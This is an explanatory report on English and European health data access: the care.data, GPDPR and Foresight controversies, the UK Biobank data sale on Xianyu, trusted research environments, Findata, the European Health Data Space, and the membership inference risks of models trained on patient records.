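England's care.data programme relied on the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which let NHS England direct a national agency to collect records and obliged GP practices to supply them. The agency planned to extract coded GP records every month, along with each patient's NHS number, date of birth and postcode, and link them to hospital records. Health service planners, researchers and some companies could then apply to use the data.

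In January 2014 NHS England sent 26.5 million households a leaflet about its care.data programme. The leaflet did not name the programme or include an opt-out form, and in a BBC poll the next month only 29% of adults remembered receiving it. Doctors' organisations and privacy campaigners objected that patients did not know about the programme, and NHS England paused it in February. Days later, newspapers reported that the agency's predecessor had given hospital records covering 47 million patients to a society of actuaries, whose work helped insurers set prices.

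Parliament then limited the release of such data to purposes that serve health or care. NHS England prepared trials in four areas, but the government closed the programme in July 2016. By then the agency had admitted that it had failed to act on about 700,000 patients' objections. Those patients had followed the official procedure for protecting their records, but their objections had no effect for more than a year.

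### The GP data collection of 2021

The government tried again in May 2021 with General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR). Under the same Act, the health secretary directed NHS Digital, then the health service's data agency, to collect coded records from every practice in England, starting on 1 July. Software would replace patients' identifiers with codes before the records left each practice.

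NHS Digital put information online and sent material to practices, but it did not write to households. Patients who wanted to keep their GP records out of the collection had about six weeks to give their practice a form. Some GPs in east London said they would withhold the data, campaigners threatened to sue, and doctors' organisations asked for a delay. In June ministers moved the start to September. In July they dropped the date, and the collection has never started. They promised at the time not to begin until patients could have data deleted after it was collected, researchers could work in a secure environment, and the public knew more about the plan.

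The 1.34 million people who used the national opt-out that June withdrew their records from unrelated research, but the collection that worried them never happened. England still lacked a central system giving researchers access to GP data. In 2024 a government-commissioned review called such a system the country's "highest data priority", according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*.

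### Foresight

GP data had already reached a national database by another route. From 2020 the health service collected coded records from GP practices for COVID-19 purposes only. Researchers could analyse these records alongside hospital and vaccination records in NHS England's Secure Data Environment. One data sharing agreement covered a whole consortium of universities. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), ran the consortium, and its own board approved individual projects.

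medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) explains how opt-outs applied. The GP dataset left out people who had registered a GP opt-out with their practice. The national opt-out had no effect because it makes an exception for the pandemic, which medConfidential accepts was legitimate for genuine pandemic research.

Researchers at University College London and King's College London used this environment to train Foresight. The model predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, as does Delphi-2M, which was trained on UK Biobank data. Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that Foresight is based on Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. The training data contained more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI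 case study*. That is about 175 events per person. The model was to stay inside the environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data or the model.

The project began in 2023, but most people could not have heard of it until 7 May 2025, when the universities and their partners announced it. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) describes a model that could predict heart attacks, hospital stays and new diagnoses across England. It mentions the restriction to COVID-related research only in a passage about how the researchers hoped to expand the project. The data was pseudonymised, but in the same announcement the science secretary, Peter Kyle, called it "anonymised", and British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to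 predict healthcare needs* quotes the charity's chief scientific officer calling it "anonymous".

The British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), which share a committee on GP computing, said they had not known that the pandemic data was being used to train an AI model. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said GPs wanted to be sure that data "isn't being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). NHS England agreed to a pause, and its data protection officer began a review. According to the *AGD minutes* (2025) of its Advisory Group for Data, NHS England had already barred the consortium from starting new projects under the agreement.

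Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that NHS England defended the project on several grounds. An advisory group of GPs had reviewed the data sharing agreement. Only approved researchers could work in the environment, and nobody could reach it from outside. NHS staff would check any results before they were taken out.

In July 2025 medConfidential complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that no independent group had reviewed Foresight itself. medConfidential had searched the minutes of NHS England's data advisers and the GP advisory group and found no mention of the model. It also argued that a 2020 approval for research on COVID-19 and heart disease could not cover a general model begun three years later.

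These accounts are compatible, because NHS England says GPs reviewed the agreement and medConfidential says they never reviewed the project. More than 100 projects ran under that agreement, so a GP representative who approved it in 2020 could not have known that one would be a generative model. It is harder to judge whether Foresight counted as COVID research. The researchers say they predicted the "direct and indirect" outcomes of COVID-19, but almost any illness since 2020 could be an indirect outcome if the pandemic delayed the patient's treatment.

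medConfidential goes too far when it writes that everyone agrees the project skipped the necessary process, since NHS England's defence was that the process had been followed. Its evidence about who made the decisions is better. HDR UK told the regulator that NHS England decided everything. But the announcement in May credited the Data Science Centre with "rigorous approval processes" and quoted a member of the public who had helped approve the project.

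The main public account of the ICO's findings is *The Adolescent Health Study* (2026), an article by the campaign group medConfidential, which had briefed the ICO for its investigation. It reports that the ICO was already looking into a complaint from the BMA. It also reports that the ICO held NHS England, not HDR UK, legally responsible for the data, and accepted that Foresight was a COVID project but found that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules. Outsiders cannot easily check this account. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) suggests that the investigation report is not public. In September 2025 the ICO partly refused a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, according to an ICO log entry (2025). NHS England's own advisers received their August update in a confidential session.

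Foresight was still paused when its researchers posted a preprint in August 2026. They had trained several versions, including one on the full training dataset, and had begun comparing the predictions with what happened to patients. They had not requested the output check for any of those results before the pause, so nobody outside the project can say how good the model is. According to medConfidential, they have not submitted Foresight to NHS England's data advisers since then, although other projects from the consortium have gone through that review and most needed changes.

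medConfidential argues that the project's publicity therefore had no evidence behind it. This is fair to NHS England's case study, which says that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". The King's announcement is more careful, since it mostly describes what the model could do and says that training was still under way.

The 2026 direction that opened the pandemic GP data to other research doesn't help Foresight. It covers only participants in approved studies, and most of the 57 million people in Foresight's data never joined one.

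### The social licence explanation

Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods argued in *The social licence for research* (2015) that care.data failed because it did not secure a social licence, which is the acceptance an activity needs from society in addition to legal compliance. Organisations without one face continuing challenges even if they comply with every rule. For medical research, the licence depends on people believing that the work serves the public and does not exploit them. In the article's account, care.data did not secure it because the programme gave people too little reason for trust, broke with what patients expect of their GP, and left doubt about whether it was a public good.

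GPDPR and Foresight came after the case the explanation was built on, so they are better tests of it. GPDPR fits the explanation well. The government again required GPs to pass on what patients had told them, before it had a secure research environment ready, and did too little to explain who would benefit. Foresight fits less well, because it had a secure environment from the start, no company would receive the data, and predicting illness is a plausible public good. But the approvals were hard to see, and GPs did not know what was happening to records they had supplied for the pandemic.

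Iceland is harder for the theory to explain because most people supported the database. The theory can also become circular if the only evidence that a programme lacked a social licence is that it collapsed. Avoiding this requires an independent measure, such as opt-outs. By that measure, Foresight did not lose public trust, since Understanding Patient Data's *A State of the Nation* (2026) describes opt-outs as broadly stable through 2025. Those who demonstrably lost trust in Foresight were the GPs' representatives and a campaign group.

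### Communication, doctors and broken promises

Some simpler explanations can be checked against the four cases and OpenSAFELY, a platform that analyses GP records and kept the support of doctors' organisations.

| | Iceland | care.data | GPDPR | Foresight | OpenSAFELY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many people did not know about it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Companies could use the data | Yes, one company | Yes | Yes, for some purposes | No | No |
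| Doctors' organisations objected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Many people opted out | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Poor communication contributed to all three English failures, but Iceland's database failed after a long public debate. Better publicity can also backfire. Understanding Patient Data finds that as people learn more about data use, they often become more supportive, but also more alert to risk and more likely to want a say.

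Understanding Patient Data also blames the press, arguing that stories about risks reach audiences 110 times larger than those for stories about benefits. That figure compares the total monthly visitors of the outlets that run each kind of story. It counts every visitor to the Daily Mail's website, whether or not they read the story, so the true gap in readership is unknown. Negative stories probably do travel further, but in all three English cases the reporters had something real to report.

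Doctors' opposition is the only explanation in the table that applies to all four failures but not to OpenSAFELY. GPs have unusual influence because patients trust them. In a 2023 survey cited by Understanding Patient Data, 69% of people trusted their GP practice with their data and 34% trusted the national government. Some critics think doctors are defending their own power. One GP, commenting on Pulse's report about Foresight, called the BMA "monopolists trying to protect their monopoly". Ali, a trainee GP, is more sympathetic to doctors' interest in keeping control and worries that control of records is passing from clinicians to politicians.

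Neither motive makes the doctors wrong about what patients had been told, and a programme can fail where neither is present. medConfidential describes a Scottish government survey that asked more than 130,000 schoolchildren about their lives, including, for older pupils, their sexual experiences. According to the form given to pupils, the local authority would not tell anyone their answers. According to a different website, individual answers might be shared for research, and a government-created charity later advertised the data to researchers. After an outcry, the government and the researchers deleted the data. The problem was that the children and the researchers had been told different things about who could see the answers. Doctors did not hold this data, and the dispute was not about commercial use.

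Foresight had a similar problem, since GP practices had supplied the records for COVID-19 purposes and then read about a model that could predict heart attacks. GPDPR failed before collecting any data, so a broken promise explains less of its failure. The dispute was about how fast the government was moving and how little choice it gave people.

### What people think of commercial use

Many people accept the reuse of health data only under certain conditions. In Understanding Patient Data's poll of May 2026, 40% of people were comfortable with the use of their own data, 49% said it depended on the situation and 11% were not comfortable. The organisation combines the first two groups and reports that 89% are comfortable. That is a generous reading, because many people who say "it depends" might object to a particular project.

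One condition is who gets the data. In the same poll, 47% supported the NHS working with research organisations to make better use of patient data, 46% supported work with universities and 44% with charities, but only 35% with technology companies. When people chose from a list of concerns, 44% picked access by the wrong people, 40% security and 30% the involvement of companies. Commercial use lowers support, but less than one might expect from the arguments over care.data.

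Answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a YouGov survey for the campaign group Eko in July 2026, 76% of adults said it was unacceptable for American technology firms to handle patients' medical data for the NHS. The question named a foreign industry and was asked during a heated dispute over Palantir, so the result reflects something narrower than opposition to all companies.

People who have time to discuss the reuse of health data tend to ask who benefits. In *Foundations of Fairness*, a 2020 project by Understanding Patient Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute, participants cared more about whether the arrangement was fair than about who had access. They worried that companies would take too much of the value of NHS data and that officials would make deals in private. In earlier workshops for the Wellcome Trust, published in 2016 as *The One-Way Mirror*, people generally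 ruled out uses for insurance and marketing even when they accepted other commercial research. A hospital group that sold its readmission model could therefore justify the sale better if it published the contract and offered the model cheaply to the hospitals that supplied records.

Self-reported reactions to scandals are less useful than answers to a question repeated over time. Among people who remembered the 2026 stories about UK Biobank records being offered for sale, 43% said the coverage had made them more supportive of using patient data and 24% said less supportive. Either many people admired how UK Biobank responded, or they were answering a different question from the one the pollsters asked. On a repeated question, the share of people confident that the NHS has strong protections for health data fell from 58% in July 2025 to 52% in May 2026.

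### A programme that kept its support

OpenSAFELY is a good comparison with Foresight because it let researchers use GP records during the same period and for the same restricted purpose. Academics in Oxford and London built it in 2020 with the companies that supply GP software. Researchers can run analyses on it without seeing individual records, and the public can see every approved project and the code behind it. In 2021 three citizens' juries compared OpenSAFELY with two other pandemic data schemes and supported it most, largely because they found it the most transparent and secure. Even medConfidential, a critic of most national data schemes, cites OpenSAFELY's COVID projects as having received normal scrutiny.

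The comparison is imperfect because OpenSAFELY in those years mainly produced statistics about COVID-19, such as which groups were most likely to die, and GPs might have objected if someone had used it to train a general model. But NHS England also handled the change of purpose differently. In May 2025, the month of the Foresight announcement, it wrote to GP practices to tell them that OpenSAFELY would expand beyond COVID research, and they received this notice before they had to act on the change. With Foresight, researchers began training the model before the GPs' representatives knew about it.

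## Secure research environments and the bodies that grant access

The main advantage of a trusted research environment is that researchers can study patients' records without holding copies of them, as those who used OpenSAFELY to study COVID-19 did. A well-built environment can prevent researchers from passing records on, whereas a contract only allows them to be punished afterwards. UK Biobank relied on contracts for 12 years, then moved most researchers to a secure platform that lacked one important check. In April 2026, its volunteers' records appeared on a Chinese shopping site.

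### From application to result

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a phone call in the week after discharge keeps heart failure patients out of hospital. It needs hospital records to see who was readmitted, GP records to see which medicines patients took, and the death register to see who died at home, because those patients would otherwise be counted as having stayed out of hospital.

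The team applies to the access body, listing the people who will do the work and every type of data it wants, with a reason for each type. The access body may refuse the request or limit the data it provides. If the team asks for dates of birth but only needs to adjust for age, the access body provides ages in years instead.

The hospitals, GP practices and death register then send their records to an office that matches the ones belonging to the same patient. The office replaces the identifiers with codes specific to the project, so teams working on different projects can't join their files. The process can take months because every hospital keeps its records a little differently.

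The researchers log in to a remote desktop with statistical software. They can't copy the records to their own computers or send them over the internet. When they want to keep a result, they submit it for an output check.

The person checking looks for results that reveal information about an individual. For example, a team might produce one table showing that 57 of a small hospital's 240 heart failure patients were readmitted, and another showing that 56 of the 239 patients under 90 were. Each table looks harmless alone, but subtracting one from the other reveals that the hospital's only patient aged 90 or over was readmitted. If the team rounds every count to the nearest five, both tables show 240 patients and 55 readmissions, and the subtraction reveals nothing. The team can then take the tables out of the secure environment and publish them. A trained model is harder to check, because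 nobody can read its parameters as they would a table.

Organisations that run these environments usually describe them in terms of the Five Safes, which developed from a model that Britain's statistics office published in 2003:

- **Safe projects** have a lawful and worthwhile purpose.
- **Safe people** have the training to handle the data and answer for what they do with it.
- **Safe data** contains no more identifying detail than the project needs.
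- **Safe settings** prevent unauthorised access and copying.
- **Safe outputs** reveal nothing about an individual.

Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, so researchers can use more detailed data in a strict setting. A Welsh study of shingles vaccination and dementia, for example, needed each person's week of birth. Wales offered the vaccine to people born on or after 2 September 1933, but people born earlier never became eligible. *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia* (Eyting, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared people born just before and just after that date, who differed in little except their chance of getting the vaccine. It used the records of 282,541 adults in SAIL, the Welsh research environment. Over seven years, vaccination lowered the risk of a dementia diagnosis by 3.5 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a plausible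 range of 0.6 to 7.1 points. The comparison would have been impossible with data de-identified using the American list, which leaves only the year of birth.

The weakness of the Five Safes is that they set no minimum standard. An organisation can say in good faith that it follows all five even if one of them hardly works.

### Sending the code to the records

OpenSAFELY restricts researchers more than a remote desktop does. Researchers write their analysis code on their own computers and test it on invented patient data. They then send the code to run in the data centre of the company that already stores the GP records. They see only summary results, which trained staff check before release. A public website logs every run, so outsiders can find out whether a team tried many analyses and published only the one it preferred.

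*Factors associated with COVID-19-related death using OpenSAFELY* (Williamson, Walker and colleagues, 2020) covered 17,278,392 adults, 10,926 of whom had died with COVID-19. Black and South Asian people died at a rate almost 50% higher than white people, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, deprivation and existing illnesses. The researchers posted their first results in May 2020, within about two months of starting work, which was too little time to get consent from that many people.

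OpenSAFELY's design works best when researchers know what they want to count. Someone developing a model usually wants to look at the patients it gets wrong, to see whether the model or the records are at fault. Conventional secure environments usually allow this, but OpenSAFELY does not.

### UK Biobank's missing check

UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012. Approved teams downloaded de-identified records to their own systems after their institutions signed a contract to keep the data secure, share it with nobody and delete it when the project ended. Such downloads were normal practice at the time. By mid-2024 more than 4,000 projects had received data in this way, according to UK Biobank's (2026) board-led investigation, published in June.

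In 2021 UK Biobank opened a cloud platform to all its researchers, mainly because whole genomes were too large to download. In 2024 it made the platform the default for almost all data and blocked downloads of its own files. Researchers still needed to download their results, but nobody checked these. If a researcher altered a table of volunteers' records and saved it as a results file, the platform would allow the download. UK Biobank's rules prohibited this, and its compulsory training covered the rules. The company running the platform looked for unusual downloads, but only after they had happened.

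UK Biobank said that it followed the Five Safes. For safe settings, it cited the security terms in its contract, and for safe outputs, its review of researchers' publications. Neither would stop someone who had no intention of publishing from taking records out. In March 2026, before the listings appeared, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) described a platform "seemingly without output checking" and with no independent assessment against the Five Safes.

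| | OpenSAFELY | UK Biobank before the listings |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Approved and listed publicly | Approved and listed publicly |
| People | Approved researchers | Approved researchers, but others got in with their logins |
| Data | Coded records that researchers cannot see | Coded records that researchers can see |
| Setting | The GP software company's data centre | Cloud platform, plus older copies on researchers' systems |
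| Outputs | Staff check results before release | No check before download |

### The listings

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, an Alibaba marketplace. UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed the sale. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or freely downloadable statistics, but three appeared to offer volunteers' records. One of the three described data on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. The technology minister told Parliament that the data could include sex, age, month and year of birth, lifestyle habits and measurements from biological samples, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026).

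The government initially said that the data came from three institutions. The investigation found that a postgraduate at the Second Xiangya Hospital, who was not registered on the project, used a colleague's login to export data and offer it for sale. A temporary employee did much the same at Tongji Hospital, which the government had not named. The remaining listing showed codes issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and its partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital, but the dataset behind it matched a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank has not explained the mismatch. It has banned the other four hospitals.

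UK Biobank had carefully vetted the registered researchers, but the two people known to have taken data were not among them. A longer application form would not have stopped them, but a login check that reliably tied each account to one person might have. This version of events depends on what the hospitals told UK Biobank, most of which it could not verify. UK Biobank also had to ask the platform company for archived logs, which may be incomplete. OpenSAFELY, by contrast, makes its record of who ran what public from the start.

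UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but this is hard to be sure of. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained volunteers' records linked to one listing, and the lead researcher in Beijing, who was making separate inquiries, apparently did too. If the sellers supplied these records to investigators, they could also have supplied them to other people.

The letter introducing the investigation also overstates how well de-identification protected people. It tells volunteers that researchers receive no "indirectly identifiable information", but according to the investigation, a determined person could identify someone by combining the records with public information. UK Biobank knows of no volunteer identified against their will in 14 years, but it recommends commissioning outside research into the risk, including from new AI models, which suggests it does not regard that record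 as conclusive.

### From a size limit to an output check

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, ending all running analyses, and notified 28,582 researchers. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, told volunteers that it would monitor exports daily and limit the size of files that researchers could take out. Researchers heard they could expect to return in early May.

A size limit on exported files would have been a poor safeguard by itself. A file recording whether each of 500,000 people has a given diagnosis takes up only about 62 kilobytes, while the legitimate results of a genetic study can be thousands of times larger. A strict limit would block some honest researchers and still let a thief take the most sensitive column in the dataset. The investigation recommended checking the content of files instead, and UK Biobank agreed to keep the platform closed until it could do so.

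It had known for some time that it needed such a check. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government that GP data would not go on the platform without one. It estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it chose to develop an automated system, which was still out to tender when the listings appeared. The delay is understandable for an organisation with so many users, but it is less clear why GP records had to wait for the check when hospital diagnoses did not.

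The reopening has been slow. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced a phased return from September, at first without downloads of results. A manual check of downloads, with limited capacity, would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. Researchers could return only if they and their institutions had completed their training, filed their annual reports and deleted data from finished projects. On 22 October, Collins said an outside security firm had confirmed that the platform met the requirements, but the government and the bodies that supply health records still had to approve the reopening. They had not done so by mid-November, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester has invited researchers to a meeting on 16 December to hear about the staged reopening (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026).

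An output check can't retrieve data that has already left. About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies after their contracts ended, and around 1,200 projects could still lawfully hold downloaded data in April 2026. Some data from these copies has leaked by accident, because researchers often publish their code and sometimes upload data files with it. UK Biobank acknowledged in March that this had happened dozens of times, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026). UK Biobank now plans to audit deletions, but an auditor can only confirm that a file is missing from the places checked and can't rule out copies elsewhere.

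Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that oversight must continue after an access body approves a request. UK Biobank did require institutions to declare in annual reports that they were following the contract. Those declarations did not protect the data from people who were not supposed to have access. The oversight Inoue wants has to include evidence that does not come from the institution, such as access logs.

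medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* calls the investigation "neither comprehensive nor forensic". "Nor forensic" seems too harsh, since the investigation traced datasets to particular projects and published embarrassing figures. But the investigators were hardly independent. The five-member committee included the chair of UK Biobank's Access Committee, and its secretary was the charity's general counsel, whom the committee also interviewed. An outside risk expert assisted. The Information Commissioner's Office has asked UK Biobank about the incident and is separately looking into whether someone else committed a crime by taking the data. It has not announced a finding on either.

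### What the closure cost

By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 volunteers UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. Earlier news reports about its Chinese users had led to 166 withdrawals. The disruption to researchers was much greater, and they reported missing thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funding milestones. UK Biobank extended every project by six months, which helps with access but does not extend a doctoral student's grant. It also postponed its next data release to the first half of 2027.

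Manual checking looked too expensive in 2024, but it looks much cheaper now when set against a rough estimate of the work lost to the closure. If only a quarter of the 28,582 researchers lost one month of work each, together they lost about 7,100 months, or nearly 600 years. A team of 80 checkers would need more than seven years to do that much work. The estimate leaves out researchers who switched to other work, and the true figure could be well below or above it. The comparison also assumes that checkers would have caught the exports.

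The older, looser arrangement may still have been reasonable when it began. UKRI's *World’s largest genetic project unveils incredible new data* reports more than 9,000 peer-reviewed papers from UK Biobank data and over 30,000 registered researchers in more than 90 countries. Most of those papers date from the years when researchers could download what they needed, and a strict environment in 2012 might have kept many researchers out. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre warns against treating "every researcher as a risk", and thinks that the investigation avoided this. But the new rules bring back some of the old obstacles. UK Biobank's *Applying for a data access exemption* explains that, by May, the organisation had stopped considering requests for exemptions from the platform. It had created those exemptions partly because the platform lacked tools that imaging researchers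 needed.

### Finland's single permit office

Finland tried to make access safer and simpler through its Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data, which took effect in May 2019 and created Findata, a permit authority within the national public health institute. Before that, a researcher who wanted records from three hospitals and a national register had to apply to each one. Findata now makes one decision for any project that combines records from several organisations or uses records from private clinics. It also links the data and provides a secure environment called Kapseli.

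The law gives Findata three months to decide on a complete application, or six for a difficult one, and normally another 60 working days to deliver the data. A straightforward project should therefore take about half a year. Under Findata's early price list, a decision cost €1,000 for an application from within the EU and €3,000 for one from outside, and data preparation cost €115 an hour. An EU team whose data took 40 hours to prepare would have paid Findata €5,600. It would also have paid hospitals and registers to extract their records, and paid rent for the secure environment.

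Researchers soon complained about delays and costs. Early applicants often waited longer than the law allowed, and they could not know the full price when they applied because each record holder worked out its own costs later. Since May 2022, researchers have also had to analyse the data in an environment that has passed an outside security audit. This was a particular problem for international studies, whose members were used to pooling data at one university, often in a country with no audited environment. Findata's permits don't show how many studies researchers gave up, because they don't cover teams that never applied.

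Finland introduced a new office, new prices and a new security standard within three years, which caused part of the trouble. But a single permit office also has a lasting disadvantage. Although it spares researchers from filing several applications, they all wait in the same queue, so a staff shortage at that office delays applicants across the country. The government that took office in 2023 promised to revise the law to make research easier.

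Findata would be of limited use to the company building the readmission model. Finnish law allows permits to use individual records for scientific research, but a company that wants data for product development can generally get only aggregate statistics, which aren't enough to train the model.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, created by Regulation 2025/327, extends a system similar to Finland's to the whole EU and is more permissive towards product developers. Most of its rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, and those for genetic data, clinical trials and research cohorts follow in March 2031. Once an access body has issued a permit, hospitals and other data holders will have to supply the records, except those of patients who have opted out. Section 251 approval in England does not oblige holders to supply records.

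Researchers and companies may apply to use data for scientific research in health and care. The regulation expressly counts developing products and services, and training, testing and evaluating algorithms, as such research if the work is meant to benefit patients, professionals or other users. People may also use the data for teaching and improving care. Only public bodies may use it for public health surveillance, policymaking and official statistics.

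The regulation bans some uses even if an applicant calls them research:

- decisions that harm a person or group on the basis of their data
- decisions about job offers, or worse terms for insurance or credit
- advertising and marketing
- products that may harm people, such as tobacco, weapons or services designed to be addictive
- activities that conflict with national ethics rules

These bans are clearer than anything in UK Biobank's consent form. The hospital group's company could train its model, but an insurer could not use the data to charge recently discharged patients more. However, a model that predicts readmission could also help an insurer set those higher prices, and the company might sell it to one years after the permit ended. The bans are easiest to apply to permit holders who use the data directly.

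Access bodies must provide anonymised data if it is enough for the purpose. Otherwise they may provide pseudonymised data, but must not give the user the means of reversing the codes. Users who re-identify someone or take personal data out of the secure environment can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. UK Biobank's main sanction was to ban the institutions. A large fine would worry a company more than a ban, but it might not deter a postgraduate outside the EU using a borrowed password.

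The official timetable is slower than Finland's:

| Step | Normal limit | With extension |
|---|---|---|
| Access body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 6 months |
| Holders supply the records | 3 months | 6 months |
| Access body makes the data available | 2 months | 2 months |
| Total | 8 months | 14 months |

Eight months is tolerable for a study of past patients but too long for an epidemic. OpenSAFELY produced its main early finding in a fraction of that time. The timetable is also a poor fit for a company that needs to retrain a model every few months, although one permit can last up to ten years and so cover several rounds of training. Access bodies may charge fees that reflect their own costs and those of the record holders, and countries may offer discounts to users such as universities and very small firms. Users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing.

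By March 2027, countries must tell the Commission which access bodies they have chosen, and the Commission must set the technical requirements for secure environments. Finland can build on Findata and France on its Health Data Hub, both set up in 2019. Germany's 2024 Health Data Use Act gives a coordinating role to the federal medicines agency. Other countries have much less in place. TEHDAS2, a joint project of European countries, has been drafting common guidelines on applications, fees and secure environments, and is due to finish this month.

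Finland's experience suggests that the day applicants start getting data on time will matter more than March 2029. A country that opens an access body without enough staff could make research slower than it is now, because researchers who now arrange access with a single hospital may have to join the national queue. The regulation allows a faster procedure for record holders that a country has designated as trusted. These holders assess applications for their own data, although the access body still makes the final decision.

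UK Biobank's experience suggests checking early how results will leave the environment. The regulation allows users to download only non-personal data. The university team can easily meet this requirement with its rounded tables. The company would want to take out the trained model, but if the model has memorised patients' records, the access body would have to keep it in the environment.

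## When the result of the research is a trained model

Before the company can sell its readmission model, it has to take a file of parameters out of the secure environment. A checker can protect the patients in a table by rounding its numbers, but no single parameter in a model with ten million of them describes one patient. Ruth Adler's record, like every other patient's, slightly shifted many of the parameters, so the checker can't identify the part that came from her.

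Checkers have good software for ordinary results. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes SACRO, a free toolkit that assesses the disclosure risk of tables, plots and statistical models as researchers produce them. Checkers had no comparable software for trained models in 2021, when *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* reported that secure environments lacked mature processes for these models and relied partly on manual checking that was probably not fit for purpose.

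A few types of model are easy to judge. A nearest-neighbour model makes predictions by looking up the most similar past patients, so its file contains their records and nobody should release it. With most other types, the checker has to test how the model behaves.

### What a model can reveal

Memorisation means that a model retains details of individual training records that can reappear in its outputs. Researchers measure it by training many models, half of them without a given record, and comparing the two groups' predictions for that record.

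Models often make slightly more confident predictions about records they were trained on, and membership inference exploits this difference. Someone who already has a patient's record can enter it into the model and judge from the confidence of the prediction whether the patient was in the training data. For the readmission model, this would reveal only that the person had been in one of the group's hospitals. But if a model was trained on people with a particular disease, it can reveal a diagnosis, as *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) points out.

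Researchers measure the risk with two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of people in the training data whom an attacker correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other people whom the attacker wrongly flags. If an attacker tests 10,000 people from each group and wrongly flags 100 who weren't in the data, the false-positive rate is 1%. Correctly flagging 100 people who were in the data would then be no better than chance, while flagging 5,000 would be a serious leak.

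Researchers usually set a very low false-positive rate and measure how many members of the training set an attacker can still identify. They do this because an attacker who is sure about a few people can harm them more than one who is right 52% of the time about everybody. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) argues that this measure also fits the GDPR's test for singling people out.

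### Low averages and exposed individuals

Averaged over all patients, the leaks look small. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested Llemr, a language model that answers questions about patients' records, using 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 others. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack detected 1.46% of the training pairs. It flagged 146 pairs correctly and 100 wrongly, so an attacker would be right about 59% of the flagged pairs. Rewording the questions made little difference (1.59%), which matters because a real attacker would rarely know the exact wording.

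*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) found even less evidence of memorization in EHRMamba2, a model trained on coded records from MIMIC-IV, a public American hospital dataset. Like Delphi-2M, EHRMamba2 generates the next events in a patient's history. The researchers could not reliably distinguish patients in the training data from others, even when they gave the model long stretches of each patient's history.

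A low average risk can hide a few patients whose presence in the training data is easy to detect. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk for each patient in seven clinical datasets, including scans, heart tracings and emergency department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, to compare about 100 models trained on a given patient's data with about 100 trained without it. The average attack did little better than guessing, but in every dataset, attacks on some patients were almost always right.

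The risk grew with the size of the model. In a set of skin images, the share of people whom an attacker could detect almost perfectly rose from zero with the smallest network to about one in ten with a much larger one. The larger network also made better diagnoses, so a developer who chose the smallest one to reduce the risk would get worse diagnoses. In the emergency department data, records of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset, and records of Black patients were 31% more common.

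This makes the other two studies less reassuring, because neither measured membership risk for each patient. But the 200 models gave Knolle and colleagues far more information about each patient than a real attacker would have. In a more realistic test on two public chest X-ray models, with just one other model for comparison, they scored 0.61 and 0.65 on the scale where 0.5 is chance. These scores may slightly overstate the attack's success, since the X-rays inside and outside the training data came from different hospitals.

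*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) doubts that membership inference attacks matter much in practice. An attacker can learn a hidden fact about someone for certain only if the training set covers the whole population, because otherwise the matching record might belong to somebody else. But if the data covers everyone, the attacker already knows that the target is in it. The attacker must also already know a great deal about the target. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, similarly accept that an ordinary data breach is often an easier way to get the same information.

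This argument is convincing for the readmission model, which covers patients with every kind of illness. It is less convincing for a model trained only on cancer patients, because membership in the training data then reveals that a person had cancer. An attacker also does not always need a full record. Some emergency patients remained easy to detect when Knolle and colleagues used only basic information such as age, sex, symptoms and vital signs. An insurer might have someone's blood pressure from a hospital visit, though a stranger rarely would.

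### Telling a leak from a general pattern

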